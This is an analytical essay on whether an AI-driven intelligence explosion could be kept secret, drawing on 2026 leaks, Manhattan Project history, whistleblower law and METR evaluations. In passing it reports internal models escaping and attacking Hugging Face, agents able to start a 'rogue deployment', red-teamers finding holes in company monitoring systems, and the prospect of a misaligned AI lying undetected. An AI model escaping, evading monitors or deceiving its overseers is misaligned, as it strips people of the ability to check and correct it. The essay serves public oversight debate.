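"Nationalization" could mean many different events, so forecasters have to specify which ones count. The government has already forced a company to withdraw a frontier model, but it has not so far taken majority ownership of a leading laboratory. For state-directed secrecy, a better question would be whether officials will prevent a company from releasing its strongest model for at least six months. Even that would be hard to settle, because the public might not know the model existed.

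The five claims can at least show how sensitive the overall answer is. These figures are only an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that each claim has a 70% chance of being true and that the chances are independent. The probability that all five are true is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

or 17%. At 90% each, it is 59%. Someone who finds every step of the argument fairly plausible may therefore still think the conclusion improbable, and a modest increase in confidence about each step more than triples the result.

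The claims are probably not independent, however. A frightening demonstration would make officials more likely to value the models, to demand early access and to prefer secrecy, and would also make companies more willing to cooperate. Suppose there is an even chance of such a scare. If it happens, each claim has a 90% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 50% chance. Each claim still has a 70% chance overall, but the probability that all five are true is now

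0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ = 0.31

or 31%, nearly double the earlier figure. If the five claims always stood or fell together, it would be 70%.

Some of these claims could also work against each other. Officials who see a model early can ask for better safeguards before launch, which leaves them less reason to keep it internal. A very valuable model gives the government more reason to want it and the company more reason to resist. Multiplying the claims' probabilities also ignores timing, and a forecast for 2027 should differ from one for 2035.

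The combined probability also depends heavily on the least likely claim. If four of the claims each have a 95% chance of being true and the fifth, that officials prefer secrecy, has only a 30% chance, the chance that all five are true is 24%, assuming independence. Raising the 30% to 60% doubles the result to 49%. Officials' conduct in 2026 suggests a fairly low chance that they would prefer secrecy for models that are good at hacking. Nobody outside the government knows how they would treat a model that could do a laboratory's research.

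## Whether such a secret could be kept

To hide an intelligence explosion, a project would have to keep it from the public, Congress and foreign intelligence services, and it could succeed with one and fail with another. The public mostly knows what companies announce and what journalists uncover. Congress controls federal spending and can make people testify, but its leaders can also agree to keep a secret from the other members. Foreign intelligence services employ people full-time to uncover secrets.

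### Why it might work

A company might try to keep its progress secret without any government involvement. Once its AI systems did the research, it would depend less on customers. It might also fear that news of very fast progress could make competitors race harder, frighten the public, or persuade officials to shut the company down or take it over. Foreign spies would also learn which laboratory to target.

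A secret known to hundreds of people would probably leak, but an automated laboratory might need to tell far fewer. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI agents, while the company moved everyone else to other projects so that no wave of departures attracted attention. The agents can't meet a journalist outside work, and their managers can read what they write and erase their memories. Managers could also interrogate the agents constantly with little downside, whereas human staff would quit. The company could also use AI to search its employees' messages for likely whistleblowers.

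Money is a bigger problem. Naive extrapolations of an intelligence explosion's cost run from $70 million to $2 trillion, and $10 billion to $100 billion is a reasonable middle guess. Private investors have paid for projects of that size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas plant in Australia, but those investors knew what they were funding. To raise money, a laboratory could keep selling older models, which are cheaper to run and less worth stealing. It could also sell limited access to businesses such as hedge funds, which pay a lot for slightly better analysis. A state project could use public money if the government found a way to hide the spending.

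In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo argues that bringing in the government also changes what happens to a leaker. If a company hasn't told the President about its project, a whistleblower might alarm the White House into stopping it. If the company has already told him that the technology is dangerous and must stay out of Chinese hands, he will first think "Traitor!" when he hears of a whistleblower. The White House can then help to find or discredit the leaker. Kokotajlo concludes that even a company with bad intentions would want the President on its side. He adds that the President couldn't judge the company's safety claims himself and would hesitate to bring in outside experts, since each of them might leak.

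The argument is strongest if only the President can stop the project, as Kokotajlo thinks is probably the case. But a hostile Congress could hold hearings, and a leaker who reached a committee or a newspaper wouldn't need the President's sympathy.

An employee who spoke out would still have to convince people. AI companies and their admirers have exaggerated so often that a post announcing the start of the intelligence explosion would look like more hype. Logs of a model doing research by itself, or a large batch of internal messages, would be much more convincing, but taking them would be riskier than talking.

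It seems plausible, though somewhat unlikely, that a company acting alone could keep an intelligence explosion secret. The company would still have competitors and shareholders, and secrecy would depend on its AI systems never doing anything that outsiders noticed.

### What would give it away

Competitors may expose the secret unintentionally by announcing the same ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Both figures compare models that outsiders can use, so the gap to the best internal models is greater. When a rival catches up, the public learns that the ability exists but not what the leader has built in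 the meantime, which could be a great deal if the leader's research is speeding up.

Nobody can hide the data centres, but a building that serves a chatbot looks the same from a satellite as one that runs AI researchers. New construction might not give the secret away either, because a company would have built most of its capacity before the explosion started. An analyst might notice that a laboratory had far more computing power than its customers could be using, but to be certain, the analyst would need to know how many requests customers make and how much computing each one takes.

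Staff also take what they know to new employers. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so researchers regularly move between rivals.

A company acting alone would also have to keep the secret from its investors. Anthropic has listed its shares on Nasdaq, and American law requires listed companies to tell shareholders about material risks. State involvement would weaken this requirement, because the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, forbids companies to put classified information in their filings.

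A laboratory might also have to let the public use its strongest models if training them required millions of conversations with customers. Kokotajlo mentions this as a way his forecast could fail, but doesn't expect it.

### Leaks and accidents in 2026

The best-documented exposure of an unreleased model was an accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anybody could search. The software behind its blog made uploads public unless the user changed a setting. One file, a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. Within days, the company also accidentally leaked the source code of its programming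 tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

The episode is weaker evidence that a state project would leak than it seems. The draft existed because Anthropic meant to announce the model. A laboratory that never plans a launch would have no draft announcement to leak, and security officers experienced with classified documents would presumably keep them off the company's blog.

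A model's own behaviour is harder to control. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous system had attacked its infrastructure. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI revealed days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face had no duty to keep OpenAI's secrets and good reason to warn its users. Giving more work to AI systems leaves fewer people who could leak, but it also makes a project depend more on those systems staying contained. If a model attacked a company abroad, the American government could do little to keep the victim quiet.

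People have also leaked information about unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Those sources had no security clearances to lose, so there would probably be fewer of them under a defence contract, but with more than two dozen to start from, some might still talk.

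The companies also reveal a lot on purpose. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Laboratories want credit for such results, and anyone can tell from the results roughly how good the hidden models are. An official directing a secret project could forbid publication.

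### The Manhattan Project and the public

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a government hiding a huge project. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a peak of 125,310 workers in June 1944. Many workers quit or lost their jobs and were replaced, so he estimates that the total by the end of the war was about 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250. Most of them did not know that they were helping to build a bomb, according to the historian Alexandra Levy in Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, had only a couple of thousand staff.

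The Manhattan Project's official history records over 1,500 leaks of classified information, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most were careless talk. In 1943 agents investigated several Southern clergymen who had preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

These figures allow a crude estimate of how leaky a smaller project would be. Suppose the project averaged 100,000 workers over the two years that produced the 1,500 cases. That is one case a month for every 1,600 workers. If members of a silo leaked at the same rate, independently of one another, then

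chance of no leak = (1 − 1/1,600)^(people × months)

For the 250-person silo in *AI 2027*, the chance of no leak is about 63% over three months and 24% over nine. These figures may be too high, because most Manhattan Project workers knew nothing worth repeating and informed people may leak more often. They may be too low if only leaks to the press count, because most of the recorded leaks never reached a newspaper.

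*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints in full a column that the Cleveland Press published in March 1944. The columnist, John Raper, had been on holiday in New Mexico. He described a guarded "mystery city" at Los Alamos, named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director and mentioned reports of huge explosions. He also passed on a rumour that Oppenheimer was working on a beam that would stop aircraft engines. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, prevented follow-up stories. He also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

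Wartime censorship was voluntary, but most editors cooperated. The colonel in charge of the plutonium plant at Hanford got newspapers to agree not to write about it, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Wellerstein thinks the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington, according to an article on History News Network. Most Americans learned of the project on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

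### What Congress and Moscow knew

The government at first paid for the bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, but by 1944 it had to ask for more. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how War Secretary Henry Stimson and the science adviser Vannevar Bush briefed seven or eight leading lawmakers, who hid $800 million under the phrase "expediting production". Officials telephoned one senator an hour before the meeting to invite him and told him not to tell even his staff. When Speaker Sam Rayburn saw an informed member talking to a reporter, he told the reporter that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter did not write about it.

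The other members of Congress had not been told the project's purpose, but many knew something was going on. In a February 1945 memorandum, Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, wrote that constituents had been bringing members rumours of great waste, and that members were growing impatient because they could learn nothing officially. He had refused to let Senator Truman's committee visit the Hanford site. He told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion and declined to answer several other questions. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who regularly inspected military sites for waste, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson suggested showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Engel eventually toured the Oak Ridge plant after Roosevelt's death.

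The secret held in Congress for about three years, but questions about spending were starting to threaten it when the war ended. A comparable AI project would be much easier to question, since private spending on AI is already a political subject. Edmondson notes that the government still hides some intelligence spending in the budget, and that senior members of the relevant committees tend to be discreet. Congressional leaders might keep the secret again, but a majority from the opposing party would have more reason than Engel did to challenge the project.

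Britain and the United States failed almost completely to keep their atomic bomb work secret from the Soviet Union. Within days of Britain's 1941 decision to begin bomb research, an informant in the British civil service told the Soviets about it, and Soviet spies heard of the American project before the FBI did, according to Smithsonian Magazine. At least four people at Los Alamos spied for Moscow: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Historians confirmed Seborer's spying only in 2019 (Carr and McGehee, 2021, *The fourth atomic spy*). Stalin reportedly knew of the project long before Truman did (The Moscow Times, 2019).

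The security staff didn't realise any of this. They tapped telephones and opened mail but caught no spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes an internal history from 1944 that credits the project's agents with preventing any substantial loss of information. If the managers of an AI project reported that they had found no spies, that would therefore be weak evidence that there were none.

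### Where the comparison breaks down

The official history attributes the wartime silence of the workers who built the atomic bomb largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, more than to fear of punishment. AI researchers work in peacetime, and some of them believe their product could kill everyone. A project could select people who don't believe this, but it would then lose many of the staff best placed to notice a problem.

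Other differences favour secrecy. The bomb took about three years and needed whole towns, while an intelligence explosion might last only a few months and use existing buildings. Keeping a secret among 250 people for that long is much easier than keeping one for years around tens of thousands of curious neighbours.

Theft would matter more and take effect sooner than it did with the atomic bomb. In October 1945 Soviet intelligence sent its chief, Lavrenti Beria, a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. The Soviet Union needed almost four more years to test one, partly because it had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have enough chips. Algorithmic secrets are even easier to use, since they let thieves get more out of the chips they already have. Chinese intelligence would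 need only one source among the staff and wouldn't publish what it learned, so the public could remain unaware for months after the Chinese government found out.

### Two secrets at Google

Corporate projects are in some ways a closer match. In spring 2017 Google began work on Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block results the Chinese government disliked. Only a few hundred of the company's 88,000 employees knew about it. After The Intercept published leaked documents in August 2018, more than 1,400 employees signed a protest letter. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

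Maven was a Pentagon contract to help analyse drone footage with AI. Google joined in September 2017, and the press reported its role the following March, after employees had begun to argue about it internally. Thousands of employees signed a petition, about a dozen resigned, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract.

People often cite these cases, fairly, as evidence that technology workers can't keep secrets they find immoral. But several hundred people without clearances kept Dragonfly out of the newspapers for over a year, even though many of their colleagues would hate the project. Some intelligence explosions might take less time than that. Kokotajlo also points out that automated research would need fewer people than either project did.

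Publicity was effective because Google needed to keep its engineers. At an automated laboratory, the pressure from exposure would have to come from customers, courts or voters.

### What a cleared employee may report

Suppose a researcher at a laboratory under a Defense Department contract thinks the company is hiding signs of misalignment. A federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including gross waste, breaches of law related to the contract and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It covers reports to the department's inspector general (its internal watchdog), the officials who manage the contract, the Justice Department, members and committees of Congress, and company managers who investigate misconduct, but not reports to newspapers.

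The law requires a danger to be specific, so a suspicion that a model might deceive its makers next year may not qualify. The law also creates no new right to disclose classified information. The researcher must find a recipient who has the necessary clearance and a need to know, and must use a secure channel. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but most of their staff do. An email to a senator's office describing a classified test result could be a crime, even though the senator may lawfully receive the complaint.

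If an intelligence agency such as the NSA ran the project, whistleblowers would instead use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets employees and contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't forward the complaint, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions about secure contact. At a research progress multiplier of 10, those three weeks would bring about as much algorithmic progress as seven months of research at human pace.

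The procedure has already failed once when a complaint concerned the President. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The committees received it in late September, more than three weeks after the deadline, because the inspector general had told them it existed. A president can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

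An employee who gives classified information to the press can be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison for each offence. Courts have not let defendants argue that the disclosure benefited the public. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, leaked a single report on Russian election hacking in 2017 and was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

Officials could also revoke the employee's clearance. The law forbids them to do this in retaliation, but appeals mostly stay inside the executive branch, and judges have generally refused to second-guess clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. At a laboratory where every job required a clearance, losing it would end the employee's career there. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. It also lets people with clearances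 challenge a classification, but only through official channels.

An employee without a clearance who reveals company secrets mainly risks dismissal and a lawsuit. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law, but running a dangerous model internally may not be illegal. Since January 2026 a Californian statute has protected some staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and there are proposals to extend such protection nationally. If the work were classified, an employee could go to prison for telling a friend about it, and would find it no easier to prove that the danger is real.

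### How long the gap could last

In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a frontier capability first existing and its public announcement. He predicted that leaders of an AGI project would try to hide it for longer.

The gap was shorter in the best recent case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that the company started using an early version internally on 24 February, after a review of its alignment. The accidental leak came 30 days later, and Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. The ability must have existed somewhat earlier, since Anthropic tested the model before letting staff use it, but the gap was probably closer to two months than to nine.

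But knowing about the model did not give people access to it, and Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. OpenAI did something similar in July 2025, when it announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Companies now seem to announce a new ability fairly early and hold back the model for much longer. This suits them because announcements attract investors and staff, while releases help competitors.

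In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the delay before release to grow. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance AI research, including safeguards against misuse, arrangements with cloud companies and training for tasks such as making slides. He also thinks laboratories might prefer to avoid the political reaction if each new model threatened another group of office jobs. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could also slow its releases.

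The following estimates extrapolate from this handful of cases and are very uncertain.

| | Company alone | Vetted project under state direction |
|---|---|---|
| Public learns that the capability exists | One to four months | Three to nine months, possibly a year |
| Congress | About when the public does | A few leaders early, most members with the public |
| Chinese intelligence | Weeks to months | Weeks to months, unless security improves a great deal |

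The estimate for a state project is longer than the one for a company because officials could stop announcements and require security clearances for staff, which would remove most of the ways outsiders learned about models in 2026. But vetting takes months, and a project would leak more until the vetting was finished. If the explosion started before then, the gap would probably be closer to the company's.

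Any of these gaps would hide much more during an intelligence explosion. If algorithmic research ran 10 times faster than at the human pace, nine months would cover seven and a half years of human-paced work.

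## What outsiders could no longer check

Outsiders learn about AI-driven research from customers, invited testers, independent evaluators, published papers, leaks, legislatures, courts and the testing institutes of allied governments. What they can still learn under secrecy depends on whether a company holds a model back on its own, officials supervise the laboratory without classifying its research, or officials classify the research too. No government has publicly classified the research of a frontier laboratory, so the last column below is a guess based on how other secret programmes work.

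| Channel | Company secrecy | State oversight | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Older or weaker models | The same, sometimes later | Civilian versions, if officials allow any |
| Invited testers | Whoever the company picks | Officials can object to a tester | Cleared testers, secret results |
| Independent evaluators | Conclusions and part of the evidence | Company and officials both redact | Reports to officials, perhaps a public summary |
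| Scientific papers | Results, few methods | Results that officials consider harmless | Only what a censor passes |
| Press and employees | Leaks, at the risk of a job | Leaks, with officials helping to find the source | Leaks, at the risk of prison |
| Legislatures and courts | Subpoenas, hearings, lawsuits | The same, if the executive cooperates | Closed briefings; judges may never see the evidence |
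| Allied testing institutes | What the company agrees to | What Washington permits | What Washington shares with close allies |

### Customers and invited testers

A released model has millions of users, and if it could do a researcher's job, some of them would notice. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automated research, and found that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It eventually agreed because of later tests, and because nobody had reported automating research with the model after its release. If Anthropic had kept the model internal, METR could have concluded nothing from the lack of such reports.

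People who see only released models can also miss an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), notes that one could argue from a chart of public models that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's internal models rules out that interpretation and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

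Invited testers can examine systems that customers never use. METR's *Updates* list two exercises on the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's, and in October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. That one or two people could find them in three weeks suggests that the companies' own staff had overlooked quite a lot. Neither exercise could have happened without an invitation. If the testers had needed security clearances, they would have waited much longer for them than the work took.

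### Evaluators and scientists

Independent evaluators currently see more than other outsiders. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. They concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without any person knowing.

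METR has been fairly open about the compromises it made for this access. It explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that this shaped the process. It offered them a "silent exit option", which let them leave without publicity. The published text omits some details that supported its main claims, without noting the omissions. METR set itself a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. It kept control over publication, sending the companies a draft a week before the planned date for their information, not their approval, though it made minor edits in response to their comments. Still, an evaluator in this position has to decide which facts are worth a dispute, and readers don't see the facts it decides not to fight for.

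State oversight wouldn't necessarily end independent evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and mentioned that it was signing a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A government that has just asked for evaluators has some reason to keep them. However, officials would probably want to make their own redactions, and evaluators with security clearances could lose them.

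Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence along with their verdicts. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She accepts that other scientists have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators explain their methods, other people can tell a competent one from one that is merely friendly to the company. Outside scientists also have different incentives from employees, since they would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less from faster AI development.

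Publication also helps rival laboratories learn from each other. Cotra reports that companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so their researchers study one another's papers and system cards to see how others train and monitor their models. These documents are usually too vague to copy from. A national project that merged the laboratories would solve this problem by letting former competitors talk directly, but it would leave outside scientists with even less to read.

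### Leaks, hearings and trials

Leaks more often reveal what insiders believe than what they have measured. The employees who told Mills about much stronger unreleased models could not give readers a way to test them. A leak can lead to a hearing, though, and legislators can ask questions that a company would ignore from a journalist. In September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the government seven weeks after the attack became public. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asked what duty companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

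Courts can order a company to hand over documents, which customers and evaluators cannot do, but classification could make that power much less useful. The American government can claim a state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a trial, even one between private parties, and sometimes ends the case. The leading precedent concerns an Air Force bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers killed in the crash sued, and in 1953 the Supreme Court let the government withhold the accident report without any judge having read it. Nearly fifty years later, a daughter of one of the engineers found a declassified copy, which contained a good deal about poor maintenance but little about the equipment.

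### Allied testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tests American models for the British government, so it is one of the few competent testers that an American president does not control. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, and that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer.

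The British government has since been more reassuring. In a written answer of 3 December, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore described strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and said the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. The question had mentioned Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, but Elmore didn't say whether the institute would see that model. Most models in a secret project would have no release date, so they may never be tested this way.

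### How far behind outsiders would be

Suppose the public hears of a new capability three to nine months after the laboratory has it, the gap that Kokotajlo considers typical, while AI help makes algorithmic research run ten times faster. In months of research at the old, human pace, outsiders are then behind by

lag in algorithms = delay × multiplier = 3 × 10 to 9 × 10 = 30 to 90 months

Compute keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so total progress speeds up only about five times:

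lag in total progress = delay × total speed-up = 3 × 5 to 9 × 5 = 15 to 45 months

With the unrounded speed-up of 5.5, the range is 16.5 to 49.5 months. With a total speed-up of 2, roughly what METR found at Anthropic, the same delay leaves outsiders 6 to 18 months behind.

The multiplier would probably rise during the delay, which would lengthen the lag. If it climbed from 10 to 50 in three months, as in *AI 2027*, and grew by the same percentage every week, those months would contain about 75 months of human-paced algorithmic research, compared with 30 if it stayed at 10.

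Diminishing returns would limit how far outsiders fall behind. If training costs halve once a year at human pace, as in the illustration by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, a lag equal to 30 to 90 months of human-pace research hides 2.5 to 7.5 halvings. The laboratory could then train an equally good model for between about a sixth and a 180th of the cost outsiders would expect. But if only five halvings were available, the low end of their range, research at ten times the human pace would use them up in six months. With a nine-month delay, the public would learn that the explosion had started three months after it ended.

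Checking also takes time. On 5 November 2026, METR published its verdict on the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. That is quick for an independent review of confidential material. At a multiplier of 10, the same delay would cover three years of human-paced research, and the verdict would describe models that the laboratory had long since replaced.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

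Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project is the fullest argument that training artificial general intelligence in secret would be wrong. He means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. The argument has roughly these premises:

1. A laboratory will be able to hide such a system for some months, and its leaders will want to.
2. Only a few dozen people will therefore be responsible for judging whether the AI is aligned.
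3. A similarly small group of executives and officials will read their reports and decide which risks to accept.
4. In a hurried and largely automated project, this group will miss serious errors.
5. Even if the AI turns out to be aligned, the group will have unprecedented power.

The first four are his reasons for calling secret training unsafe, and the fifth is mostly why he calls it unethical.

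Some of the decisions in the third premise are not technical. Kokotajlo imagines the group deciding whether an AI should ever lie for the greater good, and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagree. The group might also have to decide whether to retrain a system so that people can follow its reasoning, when this would take more time and money and produce a weaker model. He compares the group to the Manhattan Project physicists who worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, did some calculations and concluded that it was safe. They were also a small, secret group, and they were right, but they had a theory that let them calculate the answer. Kokotajlo thinks AI developers have no comparable theory, and expects their arguments to involve more speculation and less calculation.

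The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that leave people free to notice and fix them from failures that make the AI try to prevent this. Once an AI is more capable than people and has wide permissions, a single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic, and he expects a few in any rushed project. So he thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its overseers believe is aligned. He gives rough odds for the outcomes in a footnote, but they add little because they sum to 95% and leave out two of the numbered types.

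He estimates that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety arguments and studying the models. The red-teaming results partly support him, since one or two outsiders found weaknesses within weeks. But they were working on monitoring software that people can understand, whereas in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the public gets Agent-5 and nobody is clever enough to catch it lying. Extra reviewers are therefore most useful early in an intelligence explosion, which is also when a three-month delay would do the most damage.

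On the fifth premise, Kokotajlo hopes the insiders would hand power back, and he doesn't assume they are villains. But they might fear being tried for reckless decisions they had made, and ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial.

Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous. He expected it to start an intense race that somebody would win by cutting corners on safety, and he thought the best protection against bad people was for good people to develop powerful AI first. He now thinks that rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not Americans do, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He had also treated openness too simply, as a choice between publishing the weights and hiding everything. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and to be able to criticise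 the people in charge, and scientists to be able to study the models, without terrorists getting the weights.

One reader of the AI Futures Project essay objects that going public wouldn't spread the power. If a company tried to share it, the reader expects that the government would notice and take control, or that a badly designed vote would produce a nearly random outcome. Kokotajlo partly agrees, because he expects the same tiny group to make the final decisions even under his proposals. He hopes that a group under observation will find it harder to seize power and will at least hear some objections first.

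### The case for secrecy

The usual defence of secrecy is that published methods help competitors. Anthropic says it shares more with evaluators than with the public for this reason, and because it fears helping malicious actors. Kokotajlo answers that publishing a safety case and a list of capabilities would mostly tell China things it already knew from spying or that wouldn't speed up its AI development.

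A reader of the AI Futures Project essay objected to this answer because American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Disclosure could therefore help a company's rivals a lot by showing them which research directions work, helping them raise money, and letting them train their own models on the answers of a better one. Another reader replied that this explains why no company would disclose first, but that a rule for all companies should be judged by its effect on the whole industry. It isn't obvious that companies would spend less on safety if their rivals were closer behind. The first reader's remaining worry seems to me harder to dismiss. Companies that guard their secrets well may also be more careful in general, so forced openness might mostly benefit the reckless ones.

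Secrecy also limits misuse. The same reader noted that laboratories don't give even academics access to models without safety training. The reply was that a company could give a limited number of researchers monitored access. The reader largely accepted this and suggested that people audit about 0.1% of the transcripts with AI help. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep the weights secure, but a much weaker reason to hide test results.

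Officials can also see classified evidence. Whether a laboratory can safely slow down depends on how close its rivals are, and the public can't judge that without intelligence reports. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Photographs from spy planes gave President Eisenhower good reason to doubt it, but he didn't publish them, so the public went on believing in the gap. Classified reports about China, however, wouldn't show whether an American model is misaligned. The evidence for that is inside the laboratory, and officials could release it without exposing spies.

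The strongest argument for state secrecy is that a government can compel a company, whereas METR can only ask for cooperation. In June 2026, officials withdrew two of Anthropic's models within hours, which no evaluator could have done. But a government that relies on a laboratory for its military lead has its own reasons to overlook bad news, and officials need enough expertise to recognise it. A government partner would be a better check than the public only if some of its staff were competent and had nothing to gain from the project's success.

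### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment shows how well deep access works when the public sees only part of the result. Anthropic gave METR figures on model training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, and let it interview staff. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

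Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that METR saw nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration, but they don't know its reasons, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on those reasons. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, which makes it riskier for outsiders to rely on METR's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

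METR used its access to correct the public record. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

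Outside experts had guessed even lower. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Mowshowitz is impatient with their surprise, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. Many people didn't act on that estimate until someone independent had looked into it.

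Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, called the material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but did not justify keeping it from a committee that would hold it in confidence. He gave the company until 11 December.

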